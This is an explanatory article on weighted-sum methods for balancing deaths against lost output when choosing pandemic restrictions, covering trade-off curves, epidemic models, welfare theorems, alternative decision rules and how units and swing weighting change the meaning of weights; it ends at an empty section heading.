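# Weighting health losses against economic losses when choosing how strict restrictions should be

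## What does it mean to add health and economic losses together?

A government can slow the spread of an infectious disease by banning gatherings, closing schools and restaurants, or ordering people to stay at home. Stricter measures usually lead to fewer infections and deaths, but usually also to a larger loss of income. Because the two losses are in different units, the government cannot simply pick the level of strictness with the smallest loss. One way to decide is to set an amount of money as equal to one death, convert the expected deaths into money at that rate, add the lost income, and choose the level with the smallest total. Mathematicians call this total a weighted sum, and they call the method scalarisation because it turns several losses into a single number.

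Some notation makes the method exact. Let r be the restriction level, from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (the strictest available). H(r) is the health loss expected at that level, in deaths, infections or lost years of healthy life. E(r) is the expected economic loss, in lost output or income. The exchange rate λ is the money counted as equal to one unit of health loss. The total loss is then

L(r) = λH(r) + E(r)

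and the planner looks for the r that makes L(r) smallest. Suppose H counts deaths and λ is $3 million. A policy with 8,000 expected deaths and $20 billion of lost output has a total loss of $24 billion plus $20 billion, or $44 billion.

The symbols have rough counterparts in real data. In *The Economic Costs of Health Protection During COVID-19*, Paffenholz and Wolf studied 46 countries. They used weekly infection counts for the health side, an OECD GDP tracker for the economic side, and, for the restriction level, the Oxford stringency index, which scores how strict a government's measures are.

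Some writers prefer a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimise wH(r) + (1−w)E(r). Dividing by 1−w gives λH(r) + E(r) with λ = w/(1−w). This doesn't change which r gives the lowest total, because 1−w is positive and the same for every r. So w = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and w = 0.75 to λ = 3. Interpreting either number requires knowing the units. If H is measured in deaths and E in millions of dollars, λ = 3 means that one death counts as much as a $3 million loss.

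The symbols vary from paper to paper. Asahi Noguchi (2020), in *The Economic Costs of Containing a Pandemic*, also uses λ, and describes his total as a weighted sum of economic loss and deaths. (His printed formula has a minus sign in front of λ, which must be a slip, since more deaths would then lower the total.) In *Optimal Lockdown to Manage an Epidemic* (2022), the total is c₁ times deaths, plus c₂ times infections, minus output. Here c₁ is λ, and infections have their own weight, c₂. Subtracting output is equivalent to adding lost output, because the two differ only by a constant. Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, adds lost output to deaths multiplied by the value of a statistical life, which is his λ. This value is the money people would give up for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided.

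Other papers' weights translate less exactly into λ. In *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*, Müller, Sartori and colleagues (2026) multiply the cost of infections by a "disease severity" a and add the cost of restrictions. Their a plays the same role as λ, and they concede that it is "partially subjective", since it includes a judgement about how much infections matter. But their infection cost also includes the lost productivity of sick people, so they divide losses between H and E slightly differently. In a French model, *Analysis of the Tradeoff Between Health and Economic Impacts*, a large weight α means that the economic cost dominates, so it corresponds to a small λ. *Optimal policies for mitigating pandemic costs* (2020) has separate weights for life, economic and social costs; including the social costs would require a third term in L(r).

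Most of these models optimize a whole path of restrictions over time and add up the losses along it. Using a single restriction level, r, makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Four policies and a trade-off curve

Take an invented country with four policies to choose from. The last three columns give the total loss at three different exchange rates.

| Policy | Deaths | Lost output | Total at $1m per death | Total at $3m per death | Total at $10m per death |
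|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 20,000 | $5bn | $25bn | $65bn | $205bn |
| Partial closures | 8,000 | $20bn | $28bn | $44bn | $100bn |
| Prompt lockdown | 3,000 | $45bn | $48bn | $54bn | $75bn |
| Late lockdown | 9,000 | $50bn | $59bn | $77bn | $140bn |

On a graph with deaths on the horizontal axis and lost output on the vertical axis, the advice-only policy is low and far to the right, while prompt lockdown is high and to the left. The partial-closures policy lies between them and closer to the corner where both losses would be zero. A policy is efficient if the government can lower one loss only by accepting more of the other. These three policies are efficient, and they make up the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

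Late lockdown is off the curve, above it and to the right. It results in 6,000 more deaths and $5 billion more in lost output than prompt lockdown. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the standard definition of dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is no worse on any count and better on at least one. Prompt lockdown and partial closures both dominate late lockdown.

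Each of the three efficient policies has the lowest total in one of the columns. Late lockdown never does, and it wouldn't at any other positive exchange rate, because its total exceeds that of prompt lockdown by 6,000λ plus $5 billion, which is above zero for every positive λ. Emmerich and Deutz prove the general result in the same way. If a policy is dominated, some other policy has no higher losses and at least one lower loss. With positive weights, that other policy has a smaller weighted sum, so the dominated policy can't have the minimum.

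The proof needs every weight to be above zero, although Emmerich and Deutz allow some weights to be zero when they state the result. If λ = 0, two policies with the same economic loss rank equally, even if twice as many people die under one of them. Noguchi uses the zero case to describe a dictatorship that sees no value in its citizens' lives. Its total loss is only the economic loss, and its best policy is to let the infection run.

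Governments can end up locking down late because they hesitate, even though it may seem a policy that none would choose. Kochańczyk and Lipniacki (2021), in *Pareto-based evaluation of national responses to COVID-19 pandemic*, imagine two identical countries in which daily cases double every week. Both impose the same lockdown, which cuts cases by a factor of 1.4 each week, but one starts a week later. That country reaches twice the peak in daily cases and needs about two more weeks of lockdown to bring cases down to the same level. It ends with more than double the deaths and a larger economic loss.

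They also placed real countries and US states on a graph of this kind, with deaths per million people on one axis and the cumulative drop in visits to workplaces, shops and places of recreation on the other. By 1 November 2020 Taiwan had the lowest figure on both, so it alone was on the front. New York State, Spain and the UK were at the opposite end. Spain's government, which already had a large outbreak, could not simply choose Taiwan's position. But the comparison does bring out an assumption in the notation, which is that H(r) and E(r) are the losses when the government carries out level r about as well as it can.

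A planner can also draw the trade-off curve first and choose the weights after seeing it. *The balance between traffic control and economic development in tourist cities*, a study of the Chinese city of Xi'an, represents control as an intensity between 0 and 1 and has two objectives, the cumulative number of cases and the number of tourists. It calculates the whole curve, then uses weights to select a point on it.

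### From a restriction level to infections

In epidemic work, H(r) usually comes from some version of the SIR model, which divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people (Iwamoto counts the dead with the recovered). Infected people pass the disease to some of the susceptible people they meet, so new infections rise with the shares of both groups. Infected people recover or die at a steady rate. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nothing is restricted. When only a share S of the population is still susceptible, the average is R0 × S, because the other contacts are with people who cannot catch the disease. Infections grow while R0 × S is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. If R0 is 3, the turning point comes when two thirds of people have caught the disease and a third are still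 susceptible. In general, it comes when a share 1 − 1/R0 has been infected, which is called the herd immunity threshold. People still catch the disease after that point, in falling numbers, so the total share infected ends up above the threshold.

Müller and colleagues model restrictions as a cut in transmission. They multiply R0 by 1 − r, so infections grow only while R0 × (1 − r) × S is above 1, where S is the share of the population still susceptible. With R0 at 3 and nobody immune, any r above two thirds makes the epidemic shrink from the start. At r = 0.5, each infected person infects 1.5 others at first, and growth stops when a third of the population has had the disease. If the government then lifts the restrictions, growth resumes, because two thirds of the population is still susceptible. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025)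 concludes that, for a planner with no time limit, the share of the population ever infected must end up above 1 − 1/R0 if activity eventually returns to normal. A vaccine changes that, which is why Iwamoto describes much of what restrictions do as buying time. Modellers calculate deaths by multiplying infections by a fatality rate, and Iwamoto lets that rate rise with the number of people infected at once, since hospitals have limited resources.

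The link between restrictions and economic loss is shakier. Müller and colleagues assume that a restriction level r causes a loss of r/(1 − r), in arbitrary units. The loss doubles between r = 1/2 and r = 2/3 and grows without limit as r approaches 1, because nobody can stop transmission completely. Economists more often start from output and work back to infections. Iwamoto compares two such models from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Eichenbaum and colleagues supposed that cutting economic activity could prevent at most a third of transmission, while Jones and colleagues supposed two thirds. In both models, a 30% cut in activity leaves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the contacts that depend on it, because both people who might have met go out less. Transmission therefore falls by 17% under the first assumption and by 34% under the second. The same loss of output prevents twice as much transmission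 in the second model, whatever value of λ is chosen.

Even at r = 0, people who fear infection stay at home without any order, as Iwamoto points out. A model with fixed behaviour therefore overstates the deaths that would follow if the government did nothing, and leaves out the income that would be lost anyway.

### The 2020 argument, and the same sum elsewhere

In 2020, newspapers in various countries debated when Covid-19 lockdowns should begin. *Analysis of the Tradeoff Between Health and Economic Impacts* concludes that France should have locked down by 4 March, even with a relatively large weight on the economy, if economic losses are uniform over time. Noguchi, writing in Japan that year, complained about intellectuals who held that society should meet a threat to life at any economic cost. By that standard, every government without a lockdown was disregarding human life. He replied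 that no country bans cars, although people die in road accidents everywhere, and that economies keep running although air pollution contributes to fatal asthma. His examples show that societies accept some finite λ, but not which λ is right for an epidemic.

Economists soon combined the SIR model with simple models of the economy. Iwamoto supports this approach on the grounds that epidemiological models did not include economic damage, so advice based on them alone had to ignore it. *Insights from Optimal Pandemic Shielding in a Multi-Group SEIR Framework*, which modeled Germany in November 2020, states that saving lives "must, of course, take the highest priority" but then requires the best policy to weigh health and economic losses together. Taken literally, that priority would rule out any weighing. Later studies disagreed on whether the 2020 lockdowns had been worth their cost. Iwamoto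 finds that their estimates of costs and effects were fairly stable, while the money value they put on a life varied widely.

The method is older than the pandemic and has other uses. Noguchi compares his total to the loss function that macroeconomists attribute to central banks, a weighted sum of inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. In road safety, the US Department of Transportation has an official exchange rate between lives and money, the value of a statistical life, which it uses to evaluate some of its rules, according to its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. The department has periodically reviewed research on the value of safety since 1993.

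The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long did the same for air pollution. When it tightened its limits on fine particles in 2024, it put the health benefits at up to $46 billion by 2032, far more than the cost of compliance, as the journalist Umair Irfan reports. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the agency no longer puts a dollar value on the harm to health from fine particles and ozone, though it still counts industry's costs in dollars. Its stated reason, quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), is that the old figures gave "a false sense of precision", and a spokesperson said the agency still considers the health effects. In the notation above, the EPA keeps H and E but gives no λ, so there is no L to minimise. Others still convert health losses into dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment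 Finding* (November 2026) valued the health benefits lost through the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants at more than double the EPA's own estimate of the savings.

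## Why use a weighted sum instead of another rule?

With λ at $3 million, the first death in an epidemic adds $3 million to the total loss, and the hundred-thousandth death adds $3 million too. The rate is also the same in a boom and in a depression. A planner might reject either part of this. Perhaps 100,000 deaths in one winter damage a society more than 100 times as badly as 1,000 do, or perhaps lost income should count for more when people are already poor. (Crowded hospitals aren't a reason to reject a constant rate. If crowding makes the disease deadlier, H(r) goes up, and each of the extra deaths can still count for $3 million.)

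Two well-known theoretical arguments support using a sum. Both are proofs, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But neither conclusion is exactly the weighted sum λH + E.

### Adding up people's utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the interests of different people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version of the proof that needs very little mathematics. It assumes that each person's evaluation of risky prospects fits expected utility theory, and that society's does too. In each case, every outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The proof also assumes a Pareto principle: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good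 overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The proof starts with two people, Ann and Bob, whose worst outcomes each have a utility of 0 and whose best outcomes each have a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome, rather than the worst, that the person would find exactly as good. If Ann finds an outcome exactly as good as a 60% chance of her best and a 40% chance of her worst, its utility for her is 0.6. Social utility is 0 when both have their worst outcomes and 1 when both have their best. Let w be the social utility when Ann has her best outcome and Bob his worst, and v the social utility when Bob has his best and Ann her worst.

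Suppose Ann gets an outcome with utility a for her, and Bob gets one with utility b for him. We can find the social utility x of this combination by comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives them both these outcomes and tails gives them both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann her outcome and Bob his worst, while tails gives Bob his outcome and Ann her worst. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The first has a social utility of x/2. In the second, heads has a social utility of aw, because society follows Ann's evaluation when nothing changes for Bob, and tails has bv for the same reason. The second toss therefore has a social utility of (aw + bv)/2, and since the two tosses are equally good, x = aw + bv.

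Some critics disagree with Harsanyi about how the two coin tosses compare. In the first toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in the second, exactly one of them always ends up with the worst outcome. Someone who cares about inequality may prefer the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but deny it for risky ones. Others, including the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, deny that society's evaluation has to fit expected utility theory.

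Amartya Sen accepted the proof but thought it hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). The utilities in the theorem come from attitudes to risk, and the premises don't make them proportional to wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. If utility rises more and more slowly as wellbeing increases, the same theorem leads to a prioritarian rule, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

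Harsanyi's theorem does not directly justify adding H and E, because it is about adding people's utilities, whereas H is a number of deaths and E is an amount of money. To connect them, suppose a policy leaves a person with a probability p of dying from the disease and costs them y dollars. If dying would reduce their utility by d and each lost dollar reduces it by m, their expected loss of utility is about dp + my. The planner multiplies each person's loss by that person's weight and adds the results. Suppose d and m already include these weights and each is the same for everyone. The sum is then d times the expected number of deaths plus m times the total lost income. Dividing by m gives λH + E, with λ = d/m. For an individual, this ratio is the value of a statistical life. Someone who would pay at most $300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying has a d/m of $3 million.

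This step works only if a death counts the same whoever dies, a lost dollar counts the same whoever loses it, and income losses are small enough that m stays roughly constant. The last condition fails in a deep recession. If utility depends on the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, a dollar matters about 1.43 times as much (1/0.7) to someone who has lost 30% of their income. λ should then be 30% lower, and lower still if poverty also reduces what a person would lose by dying.

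The assumption that each expected death adds the same amount to the total loss, however many there are, is more plausible, because expected utility falls in proportion to the probability of death. It would not hold if people also suffered from the scale of the deaths around them.

### Adding up scores for deaths and output

The other argument starts from a planner's ranking of policies that differ in several attributes, such as deaths and lost output. Under certain conditions, the planner can give each attribute a score and rank the policies by the sum of the scores. Gérard Debreu proved results on these conditions in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decision analysis discusses the main one, preferential independence. It requires that if two policies have the same values on some attributes, the ranking of the two does not depend on what those shared values are.

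Bouyssou and Pirlot note in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that counterexamples to independence are easy to find. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their ranking of wines depends on the main course. With deaths and lost output as the only attributes, though, independence requires only that fewer deaths be better at every level of output and that less lost output be better at every number of deaths. Most people who consider trading the two would accept both conditions.

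With only two attributes, independence alone is not enough to justify adding the scores. The ranking also has to satisfy the Thomsen condition. Suppose a planner is indifferent between 2,000 deaths with $30 billion of lost output and 5,000 deaths with $20 billion. She is also indifferent between 5,000 deaths with $45 billion and 8,000 deaths with $30 billion. The condition then requires her to be indifferent between 2,000 deaths with $45 billion and 8,000 deaths with $20 billion. Her first judgment implies that going from 2,000 to 5,000 deaths is as bad as going from $20 billion to $30 billion, and her second that going from 5,000 to 8,000 deaths is as bad as going from $30 billion to $45 billion. If scores add up, going from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths must be as bad as going from $20 billion to $45 billion.

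The theorem that Bouyssou and Pirlot state for two attributes also has technical conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, no difference may be infinitely large compared with another, and each attribute must vary finely enough to allow exact matches like those in the example.

The planner in the example can add scores, but she has no constant λ. In her first comparison, she equates 3,000 extra deaths with $10 billion, or about $3.3 million each. In the second, she equates them with $15 billion, or $5 million each. Her total would take the form λH + E only if she traded deaths for money at the same rate at all levels of loss, which neither independence nor the Thomsen condition requires. The additive-value theorems therefore support a more general sum than the λH + E used in most epidemic models.

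With three or more attributes that matter, the Thomsen condition usually doesn't have to be assumed separately, because independence implies it, but independence becomes much more demanding. If school closure were the third attribute, the planner would have to trade deaths against output at the same rate whether schools were open or shut. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* gives an example in which independence doesn't imply the Thomsen condition, because only two of the attributes can vary finely enough to give exact matches. The same might happen with a yes-or-no attribute such as school closure.

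Suppose one committee scores policies on health and another scores them on the economy, both from 0 to 100, and the government adds the two scores. In an exchange in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence isn't enough to justify this. Dyer agrees that it ensures additivity, but adds that anyone who builds the scales separately, with no explicit trade-off between attributes, also assumes that the scores measure strength of preference. The committees would need to know, for example, that going from 20 to 40 on health is exactly as big an improvement as going from 60 to 80. A planner who uses λ doesn't face this problem in the same form, because λ is a trade-off between the attributes.

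### Other rules for the same four policies

The rules below lead to different choices among the four invented policies used earlier: advice only (20,000 deaths and $5 billion of lost output), partial closures (8,000 and $20 billion), prompt lockdown (3,000 and $45 billion) and late lockdown (9,000 and $50 billion).

| Rule | What the government must specify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $3m per death | Partial closures |
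| Least lost output, with a cap on deaths | At most 5,000 deaths | Prompt lockdown |
| Fewest deaths, with a cap on lost output | At most $30bn | Partial closures |
| Strict priority for health | Which loss comes first | Prompt lockdown |
| Strict priority for output | Which loss comes first | Advice only |
| Targets, smallest total overshoot | 3,000 deaths and $16bn | Prompt lockdown |
| Targets, smallest worst overshoot | 3,000 deaths and $16bn | Partial closures |
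| Whole trade-off curve | Nothing | No choice, but late lockdown drops out |

A cap makes most sense when something changes at the limit, as when a hospital runs out of intensive-care beds. Otherwise, a small change in the cap can force a large change in policy. Lowering the cap from 8,000 deaths, which allows partial closures, to 7,999 requires prompt lockdown at an extra $25 billion, and nobody has to ask whether the change is worth it. Caps do have one technical advantage, since they can select some efficient policies that no weight selects.

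Under strict (lexicographic) priority for health, the government picks the policy with the fewest expected deaths and considers output only to break ties. Since two policies almost never have the same expected deaths, output almost never matters. The government would still choose prompt lockdown if it cost $4 trillion. With these four policies, any λ above $5 million gives the same result as strict priority, because prompt lockdown prevents 5,000 more deaths than partial closures for an extra $25 billion. But unlike any fixed λ, strict priority would also require the government to accept any other policy that saved one more life, whatever the price.

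If policymakers set a target for each loss, they still need a way to combine the overshoots. Prompt lockdown meets the target of 3,000 deaths but overshoots the target for lost output by 181%. Partial closures overshoot the deaths target by 167% and the output target by 25%. Adding the percentages favours prompt lockdown, at 181% against 192%, but comparing only the larger overshoot of each policy favours partial closures, at 167% against 181%. Minimising the largest overshoot protects against a very bad result on either target, but the other loss then affects the choice only when there is a tie. Both methods also depend on the targets, which act as hidden weights. Halving the deaths target, for example, doubles the percentage that each extra death adds.

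Loose targets cause a worse problem because they can allow a dominated policy. If the government aims for at most 10,000 deaths and at most $50 billion of lost output, partial closures, prompt lockdown and late lockdown all meet both targets. The rule doesn't rank them, so it allows late lockdown even though the other two dominate it. A weighted sum with positive weights would never choose late lockdown.

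### Budgets and health targets for cholera

Governments often plan with budgets and health targets, and Igoe, Casagrandi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reframing Optimal Control Problems for Infectious Disease Management in Low-Income Countries* that disease modellers should do the same. They object to putting a money value on illness, partly on ethical grounds and partly because the values are so uncertain. It is hard to say what a day of illness costs in a rural economy where few people use cash. One common method values a sick day at one day's GDP per person, but that figure differs more than 15-fold between the richest and poorest African countries.

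One study tested how much the weight on health matters in a model of a cholera outbreak among 100,000 people over 60 days. The government controls the vaccination rate, so the only economic loss is the cost of the campaign, and the model includes no restrictions or lost output. Each case first counted as 10 units of money, then as 1. At the lower value, the best policy involved 64% fewer vaccinations, with the campaign at full speed for 16 days instead of 55. Cases rose from 9,011 to 13,580 and deaths from 20 to 28.

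As alternatives to the weighted sum, Igoe and colleagues propose minimising cases within a fixed budget or minimising spending subject to a limit on cases. In a second set of simulations, the weighted sum, with each case counting for 1 unit, led to spending of 4,746 units, 9,814 cases and 21 deaths. Minimising cases with a budget of 4,746 units gave the same policy, as did minimising spending with a limit of 9,814 cases. So the three approaches agree if the numbers match, but they differ in whether the planner has to supply a value per case, a budget or a limit on cases.

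A budget is easier to discuss than a money value for cholera, and the effect of changing it is easy to see. Cases rose to 13,416 with half the budget and fell to 9,028 with 25% more. Each extra unit of money therefore prevented about 1.5 cases on average between the half budget and the full one, and about 0.7 between the full budget and the larger one. The weighted sum stops adding money between these two rates, where one more unit prevents one more case, because that is the exchange rate it started with. A health ministry that fixes the budget at 4,746 is implicitly accepting roughly that rate.

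The proposal can still be useful, because a ministry may know its budget but have no defensible value for a case. But if it can choose the budget, it still has to decide how much preventing a case is worth. Igoe and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't settle questions of fairness, that the costs of a campaign are hard to estimate, and that in a real outbreak a constant vaccination rate might work as well as one that needs continual adjustment.

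### Imitating a cap or a priority with weights

A modeller can also build something like a cap into a weighted sum. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) simulates Italy from January 2021, starting with 60 million people and 22,822 patients in hospital. Every day, a controller finds the policy with the lowest total cost over the next 35 days, carries out its first day, and recalculates. The controller can set transmission anywhere between a hard lockdown and full opening, and can vaccinate up to 1% of the population per day.

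The health cost in this model is zero up to 25,000 hospital patients. Above that, it is 1,000 times the square of the excess, measured in units of 5,000 patients. At 26,000 patients the cost is 40 a day, and at 30,000 it is 1,000. With a large enough weight, this penalty works almost like a hard cap, because exceeding the limit outweighs almost any economic loss. Unlike a hard cap, it can still be used when an outbreak starts above the limit. If 28,000 patients are in hospital on the first day, no policy can satisfy a cap of 25,000 that day, but the controller can still search for the lowest-cost way back below it.

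A further term, for the economy, is 8,000 for a day of full lockdown and less for milder restrictions. Another, for deaths, is 100 times the square of that day's deaths. Because of the squaring, the weight per death is not constant, and 200 deaths in one day count twice as much as 200 deaths spread evenly over two days.

Melhani and colleagues describe the weights as a "lexicographic" priority, with the economy first, hospital capacity second and deaths third. They chose this order as an extreme version of living with Covid. Yet the controller imposed a hard lockdown for about 45 days before reopening. They explain this partly by saying that reopening earlier would have pushed hospitals over the limit. Hospital numbers peaked at 22,859, and total deaths rose from 74,159 to 82,318.

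The sizes of the terms suggest a simpler explanation. Nine deaths in a day add 8,100 to the total, which is more than a day of full lockdown adds. The simulation had about 136 deaths a day over the first 60 days, and that many deaths add about 1.8 million a day, some 230 times as much as full lockdown. Over the 149-day run, the economic term could not have exceeded 1.2 million out of a total of about 179 million, and the hospital term was zero throughout, so squared deaths made up more than 99% of the total. In practice deaths came first, although the economy had by far the largest weight. The hospital term would have outweighed a day of full lockdown only above about 39,000 patients.

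To imitate strict priority with a weighted sum, a modeller has to make the top weight so large that no possible change in the lower terms could outweigh it. How large that is depends on the units and on how large each term can get. Melhani and colleagues say that the exact weights are not their subject, because lockdown followed by reopening appeared from every starting point and planning horizon they tried. But all of those runs used the same weights, and they leave comparing different weights to later work.

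### Leaving the choice open

Lee, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Strategies for Infectious Diseases*, calculated the whole trade-off curve for the first months of Covid-19 in South Korea and, as in the Xi'an study, left the choice of weights until afterwards. They ran a search algorithm a thousand times to find efficient ways of varying restrictions over time, then put the results in an online dashboard. Users enter their own value for a statistical life and estimate of the damage to GDP, and the dashboard shows the policy with the lowest total cost within seconds. Changing these values doesn't require repeating the search, which is the slow step.

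Much of the disagreement about how to value an infection had little effect on the best timing of restrictions, so a government could decide when to act without settling on an exact value. One pattern of restrictions, which begins in the fourth week after the first case and has two periods of strong measures, had the lowest cost for any value between $4,410 and $361,000 per infection. The estimate that Lee and colleagues use, $39,213, is well inside this eighty-fold range.

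It could not determine how strict restrictions should be. Within the same pattern, the share of the population infected ranges from 0.467% at the low end of the values to 0.00678% at the high end. In a country of about 52 million people, those shares are roughly 240,000 and 3,500 infections.

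## What does a given weight say?

Suppose a planner decides that preventing one death is worth €4 million. If she counts deaths in thousands and money in billions of euros, λ is 4, because a thousand deaths count as much as €4 billion. The normalised weight w is 4/5, or 0.8. If she counts deaths one at a time and keeps money in billions, λ falls to 0.004 and w to about 0.004. Both weights always lead to the same choice, although a reader who saw only the values of w might think that the first planner cared mostly about health and the second hardly cared about it.

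| Unit for deaths | Unit for money | λ | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Billions of euros | 4 | 0.8 |
| Single deaths | Billions of euros | 0.004 | 0.00398 |
| Single deaths | Millions of euros | 4 | 0.8 |
| Single deaths | Euros | 4,000,000 | 0.99999975 |

Published weights can therefore look extreme without being so. *COVID-19 pandemic control* (2020), a lockdown model, uses a weight of 100,000 for health and 1 for the economy. The French lockdown study mentioned earlier weights the economy instead, and because of its units, that weight ranges from 10^−7 to 10^−4. Readers can't tell from these numbers which study places a higher value on a life.

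Some weights are easy to interpret. In the model in *Lockdown interventions in SIR models* (Cianfanelli, Parise and colleagues, 2021), the economic loss on a given day is the share of the population in lockdown, and the health loss is κ times the share that dies that day. One set of simulations uses a κ of 20 × 365, or 7,300, so one death counts as much as keeping one person in lockdown for 7,300 days, or 20 years. If the average person produces €40,000 a year, that is €800,000 per death. If time were measured in years instead of days, the same weight would be a κ of 20.

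Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice. Replacing 4H + E with 8H + 2E doubles every policy's total, so the policy with the lowest total stays the same. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (2025) therefore simplifies its cost function by dividing it by the weight on hospitalisations, diagnosis and deaths, which leaves one number, the marginal cost of restrictions relative to the marginal cost of illness. With three kinds of loss, two ratios would remain.

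When a model measures losses in arbitrary units, a dollar value for any one loss is enough to convert the rest. In their simulation of Italy, Melhani and colleagues assign 8,000 units to a day of full lockdown, and 100 units times the square of the number of deaths to each day's deaths. They separately estimate that full lockdown costs 30% of Italy's daily output, or $1.65 billion a day, so one unit is worth about $206,000. A single death in a day then counts as $21 million. On a day with 136 deaths, one more adds $5.6 billion. They use dollars only to report results, after the controller has set the restrictions.

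### Why equal weights are not neutral

A modeller who wants to avoid taking sides may put both losses on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its worst case, and give them equal weights. If the worst cases are 100,000 deaths and €400 billion, equal weights mean that 100,000 deaths count as much as €400 billion, or €4 million per death. If the worst case is 200,000 deaths instead, equal weights mean €2 million per death. A planner who kept equal weights after learning that the disease was twice as deadly would halve the value of preventing each death without noticing.

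*A bi-objective optimization model to plan vaccination campaigns* (2023) uses a common variant, min-max scaling. This method subtracts the lowest value of each loss and divides by its range, so that both losses run from 0 to 1. According to the paper, a weight reflects a scaling factor as well as importance, and normalising avoids the effect of scale only "somewhat".

The four invented policies show what can go wrong. Among the three efficient ones, deaths range from 3,000 to 20,000 and lost output from $5 billion to $45 billion. Equal weights after min-max scaling therefore make 17,000 deaths equal to $40 billion, or $2.35 million per death, and partial closures have the lowest total. If we add a fifth policy, in which the government doesn't even issue advice, with 60,000 deaths and $3 billion of lost output, the ranges grow to 57,000 deaths and $42 billion, and equal weights now mean about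 $740,000 per death. At that rate the advice-only policy has the lowest total, so adding a policy that the government would never choose has changed which one it does choose.

The life cost can also be measured relative to hospital capacity. *Optimal policies for mitigating pandemic costs* looks for ways to reduce the costs of a pandemic under constraints such as limited hospital capacity. Suppose a model of this kind measures the life cost as the number of patients who need intensive care divided by the number hospitals can treat, and the economic cost as the share of output lost. With equal weights, a day with every intensive-care bed full then counts as much as losing a whole day's output.

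Suppose a country produces €8 billion a day and has 20,000 intensive-care beds. If patients stay for ten days and half of them die, a day with full wards means about 1,000 deaths, so equal weights imply a value of €8 million per death. With 40,000 beds, full wards would mean about 2,000 deaths a day, so adding beds would lower the implied value to €4 million per death.

Suppose the modeller then raises the life weight from 1 to 1.35 and leaves the economic weight at 1. In the country with 20,000 beds, a death now counts for €10.8 million instead of €8 million. This adds €2.8 million per death to a figure that nobody chose, although it sounds like a small adjustment to a neutral starting point. A life weight of 5 would mean €40 million per death.

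### Swing weighting

The standard remedy is to ask about the size of the change on each scale. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes how to do this when officials score options on several criteria and add up the weighted scores. It warns against asking people how important each criterion is in general. Safety, for instance, may get a very high weight because it sounds important, even if the safest and least safe options hardly differ in safety. Under swing weighting, people instead imagine an option that is worst on every criterion, consider moving one criterion at a time from worst to best, and then rank and rate these improvements. Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings gives the weights.

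For the three efficient policies, the imagined worst option has 20,000 deaths and $45 billion of lost output. An official compares cutting deaths to 3,000 with cutting lost output to $5 billion. Suppose she rates the value of the first improvement at 100 and the second at 80. The weights are then 0.56 for deaths and 0.44 for lost output. Since 80 points correspond to $40 billion, 100 points correspond to $50 billion. She therefore values preventing 17,000 deaths at $50 billion, or about $2.9 million per death.

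Adding the fifth policy changes the swings to 57,000 deaths and $42 billion. To keep the same value per death, she has to lower her rating for output from 80 to 25, which lowers its weight from 0.44 to 0.20. If she leaves the ratings at 100 and 80, the value per death falls to about $920,000 and the advice-only policy scores highest again.

People usually adjust weights too little for the range of the options they are comparing. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On scales that run from the worst to the best of the three, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0, although the cheapest saves at most $200 and is no better than the others in any other respect. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts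 who don't know the theory still set weights by importance alone.

Researchers measure the adjustment with an index that is 1 if people change their weights fully in line with the range and 0 if they don't change them at all. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs. Swing weighting therefore greatly reduced the error but didn't remove it.

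Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale in advance, using the best and worst values the decision-maker can imagine instead of those of the available options. Adding a fifth policy would then not change the weights. But the ends still determine what the weights mean, so the method works only if people have those ends in mind when they judge importance.

When only deaths and money are being compared, it is simpler to ask people for λ in euros per death. λ is a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a worse result on another. Asking for it this way needs no scale with a best and a worst end, so the answer doesn't change meaning when someone adds a policy to the list. This type of question also did best in Fischer's experiments, though people may still find it very hard to answer.

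### Counting the same loss twice

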